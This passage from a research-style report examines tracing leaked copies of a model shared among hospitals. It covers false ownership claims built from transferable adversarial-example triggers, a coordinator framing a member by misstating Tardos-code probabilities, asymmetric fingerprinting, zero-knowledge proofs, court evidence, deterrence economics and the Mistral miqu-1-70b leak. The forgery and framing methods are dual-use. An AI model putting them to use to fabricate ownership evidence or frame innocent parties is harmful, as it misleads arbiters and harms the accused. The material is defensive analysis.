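A dishonest accuser can exploit that last gap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, tested an accuser who commits to a set of triggers before the suspect's model exists. Their judge accepts a claim only if the triggers work on both the accuser's model and the suspect's, and the accuser's commitment is valid and has the earlier date.

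The attack uses adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with small changes that cause a network to give a wrong answer. The same changes often fool other networks trained for the same task. The accuser trains several models on suitable data and alters images until all the models give the same wrong answer for each one. It then registers the images and those answers as its triggers and waits for a competitor to release a model.

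Liu and colleagues tried this on six schemes. The table gives their results for the scheme by Adi and colleagues, which uses abstract images. The last column gives the strictest of three thresholds, which they set by measuring how many genuine triggers still worked in models copied from a marked one.

| Innocent model | Triggers that matched | Matches needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 48% |
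| ImageNet classifier with ten classes | 72.6% | 32% |
| Amazon's face-analysis service | 68.4% | 59% |

The first two models had a different architecture from the accuser's and different training data. Once the accuser had trained its models, making the triggers took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose own model had only 75% accuracy could claim a model with 86.3%, at a more lenient threshold. Only one of the six schemes resisted at the strictest threshold, and only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where it required every trigger to match.

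Fingerprints have the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) attacked three fingerprinting methods that compare models by their answers to test inputs. After the attacks, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

An honest coalition has to take this attack seriously, because the firm can accuse the hospitals of having used it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train independent models and reject any triggers that also match those models. For a scan reader, the judge would need a large collection of scans, which no single hospital had. A dishonest accuser might also copy the judge's models and design triggers that don't match them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making them costly.

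Their other suggestion, that the judge create the triggers, seems more practical. In a simple version, the hospitals could submit the images to an outside party, which would draw the labels at random and record them before the hospitals train the triggers into the model. With ten classes, an unrelated model will agree with about a tenth of the labels however the images were chosen, so the hospitals can calculate the false match rate as before. The outside party has to log every request, or a dishonest accuser could keep asking until it got labels it liked.

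The order of these steps is essential. DAWN, one of the schemes Liu and colleagues attacked, derives its labels from a secret key, but the accuser knows the key and can alter the images to fit the labels.

Weight marks need similar care because some weights, such as the scale factors in batch normalisation layers, are usually positive, so a matrix row of positive numbers would give a 1 for almost any network. To rule this out, the hospitals can commit to a secret number, then generate the matrix from it and a random number that someone else publishes after the commitment.

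### How a coordinator can frame a member

These precautions don't protect member 7 from the coordinator. In Shao and colleagues' FedTracker, the server generates every member's string and the matrix used to read it. Zhao and colleagues assume that the server is benign. A dishonest coordinator can write member 7's mark into version 40 and give the result to the firm. The forgery can be identical to the copy that member 7 received, so nobody could expose it by examining the model.

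With a Tardos code, the coordinator can frame a member without forging anything, by lying about the probabilities used to calculate the member's score. Only the coordinator knows these probabilities. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) shows how a dishonest seller of films or music could do this. Suppose member 7 and the leaked copy both have a 1 at a position where the true probability of a 1 was 0.5. This match should add 1 to member 7's score, but if the coordinator claims that the probability was 0.01, it adds √(0.99/0.01), or almost 10.

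A long list of tiny probabilities would look suspicious. The coordinator can instead redraw some of the probabilities at random from the distribution that the code prescribes, so the new list looks as genuine as the old one. With a setting that Tardos recommended for three colluders, each redrawn position adds an average of 2.16 to member 7's score if member 7 and the copy agree there, and subtracts 2.16 if they don't. When colluders build a copy by taking each position from one of their own at random, even an innocent member agrees with it at about three quarters of the positions. The average gain per redrawn position is therefore

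2.16 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1.08

In a code with 1,000 positions, redrawing 200 of them gives an innocent member a score of about 216, while three real colluders could expect about 212 each. In simulations by Charpentier and colleagues, a seller who changed 20% to 30% of the probabilities also raised innocent buyers' scores above the colluders' original scores.

Committing to the probabilities before release would stop this trick. Karim and colleagues similarly use commitments in their registry to stop anyone from swapping the members' strings later. Each member could also sign a receipt for the hash of its copy, so that nobody could later dispute which copy it received. But the coordinator could still leak that copy.

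### A mark that the coordinator never sees

Cryptographers worked on this problem in the 1990s on behalf of people who bought digital goods. If a seller knows what each buyer's marked copy looks like, a leaked copy proves nothing to a third party, because the seller could have leaked it. In asymmetric fingerprinting, an idea that Charpentier and colleagues credit to Birgit Pfitzmann, only the buyer knows the marked copy:

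1. The buyer chooses a secret mark and gives the seller a commitment to it.
2. Buyer and seller run a protocol that puts the mark into the buyer's copy. The seller sees neither the mark nor the finished copy.
3. If the seller finds a leaked copy, it extracts the mark and shows a judge that it fits the buyer's commitment.

The seller couldn't have produced the mark alone, so the copy must have come from the buyer or from someone who stole it from the buyer. In the hospitals' case, this would rule out the coordinator as a suspect, but not the possibility of theft.

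Tardos codes complicate the first step, because a member's string has to follow probabilities that the member mustn't know. Charpentier and colleagues solve this with a blind draw. If the probability of a 1 at some position is 0.3, the coordinator prepares ten face-down cards, three with a 1 and seven with a 0. Member 7 picks one, and the coordinator doesn't find out which.

To do this at a distance, they use a kind of encryption in which locks can be added and removed in any order. The coordinator encrypts each card with a different key and locks those keys. Member 7 picks a locked key and adds a second lock. The coordinator then removes its lock and returns the key, and member 7 removes its own lock and opens one card. They repeat this for every position. The coordinator has to publish the encrypted cards where nobody can alter them, so that it can't change the probabilities later. It also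 learns part of each member's string, without the member knowing which part, so that it can draw up a list of suspects for the judge.

The coordinator uses homomorphic encryption to write the mark. Suppose a weight should be 0.30 if member 7's bit is 0 and 0.32 if it is 1. Member 7 sends the bit encrypted, and the coordinator calculates 0.30 + 0.02 × bit without being able to read the bit. Only member 7 can decrypt the result. The method was designed for media files but could also work for a model, and only the weights that carry the mark would need this slow calculation.

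FedTracker, EmbTracker, BlackCATT, DUW and ZK-Trace can't prove an accusation to an outsider, because in all of them the coordinator knows every member's mark. BlackCATT would be especially hard to convert to an asymmetric scheme, since its coordinator trains the triggers into every copy and simulates collusion between members. An asymmetric weight mark looks more feasible, but in federated learning member 7 trains its marked copy and sends the result back, so the coordinator could read the mark from it. Film sellers don't have this problem, and the hospitals would need secure aggregation to prevent it.

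In *FedCIP* (2023), members add their own marks, and the method is compatible with secure aggregation. According to *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking*, however, the tester checks for the combined marks of everyone who contributed during a certain period. So a match seems to identify a group of contributors rather than the recipient of one copy.

*Who Leaked the Model?* (2023), which introduced DUW, objects more generally to marks that members control. A leaker won't demonstrate its own mark, so the others can prove that they co-own the model but can't identify the leaker. DUW therefore gives the server control of the marks, so the server could again frame a member.

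The ideal proof would need neither a trusted coordinator nor the suspect's cooperation. In *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-repudiation*, Pfitzmann and Sadeghi worked towards such a proof for cases where buyers want to stay anonymous. They criticised an earlier scheme because it required the accused buyer to take part in any trial.

### Proving membership without revealing the secret

An owner who demonstrates a secret in public may not be able to use it again. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedZKP*, avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the secret hidden. Each member publishes a table of bits A and a string y, and keeps two strings, s and e, to itself:

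y = As ⊕ e

The product As combines the bits of s in many different ways, and e flips some of the results. Without the flips, anyone could work out s with simple algebra, but with them nobody knows an efficient way to do it. The scheme calculates the model's watermark from all the members' public values, which ties the watermark to their secrets.

To prove that it knows s and e, a member completes many rounds of a challenge. In each round, it seals three values and must open two of them, chosen at random. Any two show that the member's calculation is consistent without revealing the secrets. An impostor can prepare for at most two of the three possible choices, so it has a 2/3 chance of passing one round and a 1.7% chance of passing ten. ZK-Trace, which builds on FedZKP, uses 331 rounds, reducing the chance of passing them all in a single attempt to about one in 10⁵⁸. It needs this many because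 an impostor can retry on its own computer as often as it likes.

The hospitals could use such a proof to show that they belong to the coalition whose mark is in the firm's model. The firm couldn't do the same, even if it copied the public values, because it doesn't know the secrets. But all ten hospitals have valid credentials and the mark is the same in every copy, so the proof can't show who leaked the model. Karim and colleagues put FedZKP's success at identifying a member at 10%, the same as guessing among ten. They also warn that a valid credential doesn't prove its holder innocent, so member 7 could pass all 331 rounds and still have sold the model.

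### Showing the evidence to a judge

Triggers lose their value once the other side has seen them, unlike a credential, which remains secret after a zero-knowledge proof. In *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment*, Lounici, Njeh and colleagues (2021) criticise existing defences against forged watermarks because they require owners to disclose either the model or the triggers to a third party. They propose countermeasures that can keep both the weights and the inputs private.

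The hospitals could also disclose only some of their triggers. If they commit to 100 triggers in a Merkle tree, they can open 20 and prove that these were in the original set, while keeping the other 80 hidden. The judge has to choose the 20, because an unrelated model would match about ten of the 100 by chance, and the hospitals could otherwise disclose only those ten as evidence.

Member 7 and the firm will also want to check the evidence, and a fair procedure would probably let them. The judge could limit the damage from disclosing the triggers by having an expert test the firm's model first. The hospitals would still have to assume that those triggers were useless for the next case.

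### Would a court accept it?

Lederer and colleagues point out that the burden of proof generally lies with the owner of the rights, so the hospitals would have to prove their case against the firm. They wrote in 2023 that lawsuits over machine-learning models had occurred but had received little media attention.

There are few court cases to go on. ETSI expects model watermarking to remain an informal way of detecting misuse, as watermarking has for films and music, because a formal system for registering and verifying marks could be very expensive. Rival claims matter less in informal use because nobody has to rule on them. On this view, a match with member 7's mark gives the hospitals good reason to investigate, but they shouldn't count on a court treating it as proof.

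The hospitals can settle much of this among themselves when they form the coalition. Their agreement can name an arbitrator, the test and the threshold before anyone is accused. It can also make each hospital answerable for its copy, even if someone else takes it. The coalition would then only have to prove that the disputed model came from that copy and that the hospital had received it. Member 7 would have accepted these terms when it joined.

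The firm never signed the agreement, so a claim against it would have to go to court. The hospitals would need to show that the firm's product comes from their model and that the firm had no right to use it, but not which member leaked the model.

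## Does the prospect of being traced deter members?

An arbitrator and an agreed test let the coalition punish member 7 after a sale. They prevent the sale only if member 7 thinks about the punishment beforehand and decides that the risk is too high. In the simplest model of that decision, leaking pays if

G > p × L

Here G is what member 7 gains from the sale, L is what it loses if the coalition punishes it, and p is the probability of punishment. The economist Gary Becker made this view of offenders influential in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats them as weighing expected gains against expected losses, much as others do when they choose a job or an investment.

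Four things have to happen before member 7 is punished. Someone has to notice the firm's product, the mark has to survive in it, the test has to name member 7, and the coalition has to impose the sanction. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. These values are only illustrative. They give

p = 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.112

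so the loss has to be about nine times the gain. If the firm pays €100,000, member 7 must stand to lose about €893,000. If it also has to hand over the €100,000 when caught, a further loss of €793,000 is enough.

### Which factor is cheapest to raise?

The table shows how much the hospitals would achieve by improving different steps.

| Improvement | Probability of punishment | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
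| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2% | 8.9 |
| The mark always survives | 16.0% | 6.3 |
| The test always names the right member | 14.0% | 7.1 |
| Both of these | 20.0% | 5.0 |
| Noticing rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 22.4% | 4.5 |
| Sanctions rise from 0.5 to 0.9 | 20.2% | 5.0 |
| Noticing rises to 0.8 and sanctions to 0.9 | 40.3% | 2.5 |

With these values, a perfect watermark and a perfect test together would deter no better than a firmer agreement about sanctions. The agreement is probably the cheapest improvement, because the hospitals pay for the lawyers once, when they form the coalition. To notice more leaks, they would have to buy and test readings every year. A reward for employees of outside firms who report a leaked model could be cheaper, since the hospitals pay it only when it works. They could also promise a lighter penalty to the first colluder who reports the others, as competition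 authorities do with price-fixing cartels.

Lowering the threshold for an accusation requires no spending, but it can make punishment less likely. Ergun, Kilian and Kumar (1999), in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks*, call missing a pirate unfortunate but a false accusation catastrophic. They argue that an owner who misidentifies an innocent person 1% of the time may never be able to accuse anyone credibly. Suppose a lower threshold raises the chance of naming member 7 from 0.8 to 0.95, but the arbitrator trusts the test less and imposes sanctions in 40% of cases instead of 50%. The probability of punishment then falls from 11.2% to 10.6%.

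### Is a one-in-two chance enough?

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues consider a model protected from the training round in which BlackCATT's miss rate for two colluders falls to about one half. They say tracing research often regards this rate as enough of a deterrent, citing Skoric and Oosterwijk.

A miss rate covers only the two middle steps, the mark's survival and the naming of a member. In the example, both succeed 56% of the time, so the miss rate is 44%. This is slightly better than the benchmark requires, but member 7 still has an 89% chance of escaping punishment. A miss rate of one half would be a strong deterrent if the coalition noticed every leak and punished every member it identified, because the loss would then have to be only twice the gain.

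The loss needed to deter a leak rises gradually with the miss rate, with no jump at one half. At a miss rate of 72%, which BlackCATT's tests found for some early copies, the loss has to be about 18 times the gain, compared with ten times at 50%. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge that members who leak before the cut-off still run a considerable risk. Ergun and colleagues were more cautious about deterrence, writing that a 10% chance of being caught "may deter some (but not all)".

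Tolerating high miss rates makes more sense for films and music than for a shared AI model. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues accept fairly high miss rates because an owner can gather evidence from several leaked works over time. If each leaked film gave an independent one-in-two chance of identifying the pirate, a pirate who leaked five films would have only a 3% chance of escaping. Pirates also share films on public networks, where the owner can find the copies.

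Neither advantage applies well to the hospitals. The firm hides the weights behind its service, and it may never need a second version. Even if it bought one, that copy might well escape tracing for the same reasons as the first, because BlackCATT gives each member the same labels throughout training.

If member 7 sells ten versions and each sale carries an 11.2% risk of punishment, the probability of at least one punishment is about 70%. But member 7 also gains from all ten sales. If the coalition punishes it only once and lets it keep the proceeds, the loss from punishment has to be more than 14 times the gain from a single sale to deter it. The agreement should therefore set a penalty for each leaked version.

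### Can colluders work out their own risk?

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues argue that tracing still deters members even under strong attacks on the mark, because colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of being caught. They are right that colluders can't estimate it for any particular copy. Members 7 and 4 can't run the coalition's test on their merged model because they don't know the secret triggers or the other members' labels.

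Members 7 and 4 can still estimate the average risk. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues published miss rates for different numbers of colluders and released their code. The two members could use it to simulate a coalition of the same size on public pictures, draw their own random labels, merge pairs of copies and count how often the test identifies a culprit. The simulation would also show them that they should leak early. Its estimate would be rough if the real coalition used different settings, but probably good enough for a business decision.

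If two members collude and share the gain equally, and the test names one of them at random, each gets half the gain and runs half the risk. Collusion therefore helps them mainly by raising the test's miss rate.

Members find it harder to estimate the probability that someone notices the leak. This uncertainty could strengthen the deterrent if they overestimate the risk or weaken it if they underestimate it. Selling without being punished can also weaken the deterrent. For example, if member 7 initially thinks the risk per sale is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, its average estimate is 27.5%. After three unpunished sales, it should lower that estimate to about 11%, or by less if it knows that investigations take years.

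The hospitals should therefore tell every member that the copies are marked, how the test works and what the penalty is, though they can keep the keys secret.

### Certain punishment or severe punishment?

In Becker's model, a coalition can make up for a low probability of punishment with a high penalty. For example, a 10% chance of losing €1 million and a 50% chance of losing €200,000 both have an expected cost of €100,000. A high penalty is appealing because the coalition can raise it in the contract without spending more on catching people.

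In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed studies of policing and prison sentences and found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. On this evidence, the hospitals should prefer the 50% chance.

It's uncertain how far this applies to organisations. Becker pointed out that offenders who respond more to probability than to severity must enjoy taking risks. Hospital boards usually don't, and might fear a small chance of losing €1 million more than a larger chance of losing less. They also have lawyers who read the contract, so they are more likely than burglars to know the penalty. But a single employee who has never read the contract may decide to leak the model.

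Cryptographers have built a similar idea into their definitions of security. They traditionally assumed either that participants follow a protocol or that they cheat whenever they can. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described participants in between, who are willing to cheat but not if they are likely to be caught. They had in mind businesses and political institutions, which would find exposure embarrassing and expensive. Most coalition members seem to fit this description.

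A protocol for such participants guarantees that the others detect cheating with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. For example, one participant prepares ten scrambled versions of a calculation. The other picks nine at random, checks them, and uses the tenth. A participant that tampered with one version escapes detection only if the other leaves that version unchecked, so the deterrence factor is 90%. If the participant prepared only two versions and the other checked one, it would be 50%. Allowing some chance of escape makes these protocols much faster than ones that rule out cheating almost completely.

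The hospitals can't copy this guarantee directly, because it covers only cheating within the protocol, where the check always takes place. Member 7 sells version 40 outside any protocol, and perhaps nobody ever checks the firm's product. In the example, the hospitals' deterrence factor is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 22%. Catching a cheater within the protocol also doesn't necessarily give the others evidence that would convince an outsider. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi, 2012) added such evidence by giving the honest participant a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check.

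### What can a member lose?

Lugan and colleagues name no penalty for a leak beyond possible limits on later downloads. Exclusion from later versions is the easiest sanction to impose, since the coordinator only has to stop sending them. If membership is worth €150,000 a year to member 7 and the project has five years left, exclusion costs it €750,000. An 11.2% chance of exclusion then deters sales worth up to €84,000. In the project's final year, it deters only sales worth up to €16,800.

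The other hospitals may also hesitate to exclude member 7, because if it holds a fifth of all the scans, they would lose those scans for future training. Member 7 can foresee this, so the threat of exclusion best deters members the coalition could manage without.

A contract penalty doesn't shrink as the project nears its end. The agreement can fix the sum in advance, so the hospitals don't have to prove how much the leak cost them. But courts in some countries refuse to enforce penalties that are out of proportion to the interest they protect, and member 7 may not have the money. The nine other hospitals might also be reluctant to take a large sum from a public hospital, because its patients would suffer.

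A deposit avoids the problem of collecting a penalty because member 7 has already paid. Cheng, Contente and colleagues intend the deposits in OML to produce a Nash equilibrium, in which no user can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so that a rational user asks for permission instead of trying to evade the rules. They consider penalties after the fact suitable for protecting an owner's income, but not for preventing harmful use. The hospitals mostly fear lost income, so deposits suit them better than they suit allied forces.

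If a hospital forfeits its deposit in every proven case, the last factor in the example rises from 0.5 to 1, which raises the probability of punishment to 22.4%. Each hospital would then have to deposit about €446,000 to deter a sale worth €100,000. At 4% interest, this would cost each hospital about €18,000 a year. If the hospitals also doubled their chance of noticing a leak, half the deposit would be enough.

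A coordinator that kept forfeited deposits would profit from framing a member, and so would the other hospitals if they shared the money. An outside escrow agent could instead hold the deposits and give any forfeited sum to a charity, after paying a reward to whoever reported the leak. A smart contract could make the payment automatically, but someone would still have to decide whether member 7 was guilty.

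### Whom can tracing not deter?

A recipient watermark does little to deter an outside thief, because it identifies only the hospital whose copy was stolen. It can still help indirectly if the agreement makes each hospital answerable for its own copy, because the hospital then has a reason to protect that copy better.

Members about to leave lose nothing by being excluded. The coalition can keep their deposits for a few years after they resign, but a buyer could wait until the coalition has returned them. A deposit is also the coalition's only leverage over a member in a country whose courts won't enforce the penalty.

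Some gains are too large for any realistic penalty to deter. If member 7 can lose at most €2 million, an 11.2% chance of punishment deters only sales worth less than €224,000. An insolvent hospital has even less to lose. In a military coalition, a partner that secretly works with the enemy may value the model far above any deposit. It would probably expect to leave the coalition anyway once the others found out.

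Deterrence also fails when an employee puts version 40 on an unprotected server by mistake, because the employee never weighs gain against loss. When an employee leaks the model on purpose, the penalty falls on the hospital while the employee gets the money or the attention. The hospital therefore has to set and enforce rules for its staff, for example by limiting who can copy the file and dismissing anyone who breaks the rules.

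### The Mistral leak

Such an employee leaked the best-known marked model to get out. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. An anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. People soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

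Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on X, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 and, in his words, distributed it "quite openly". The model was still valuable because, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported, it mostly matched or beat the company's strongest open model in early tests by users.

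Mensch's statement confirms that the copy had a watermark and attributes the leak to a customer's employee. He didn't explain how Mistral had identified the source. The watermark may have been different for each customer, which would have let Mistral identify the right one, or it may have shown only that the model was Mistral's. The customer may also have admitted the leak. The case therefore isn't evidence that Mistral used a recipient watermark to find the source.

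Mistral's public response was mild. Mensch apparently left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding that the site remove the files. The files were still online when VentureBeat published its report. In the Hugging Face discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, many users praised Mistral's reaction and asked the company to release the full-precision weights too. Several called the leak good publicity for Mistral, although one objected angrily that the model was stolen.

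Mistral may have punished the customer privately, but it announced no sanction. It had good reasons to be lenient, since the model was old and the company's reputation among developers was worth protecting. But other customers' employees could see that someone had leaked a watermarked model and that the public mostly applauded. The probability of a sanction may have been low even though Mistral apparently knew the source of the leak.

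Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023 after the company had given it to approved researchers. Well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Leaks to known recipients may be rare, or companies may prefer to settle them quietly.

### Has anyone measured deterrence?

No published study appears to have measured whether marking a shared model makes members less likely to leak it. Researchers measure miss rates and false accusation rates, but they usually assume the deterrent effect. The textbook chapter *Traitor Tracing*, for example, calls tracing a deterrent and the only weapon against recipients who leak a document.

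Known leaks can't show whether marking a model deters members, because nobody sees the leaks it prevented. A proper test would give marked copies to some organisations and unmarked copies to others, tell each group which kind it had, and compare how often they leaked. If marking cut the share of organisations that leaked from 1% to 0.5%, the researchers would need about 4,700 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to find leaks of unmarked copies, which are the hardest to trace.

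A laboratory experiment would be much cheaper. Volunteers could play coalition members who gain real money by leaking and lose money if caught, while the researchers varied the miss rate and the penalty. This could test whether people respond to a one-in-two miss rate the way tracing researchers assume. The results would be less informative about hospitals, because a volunteer who risks €20 has no patients, board or reputation to protect.
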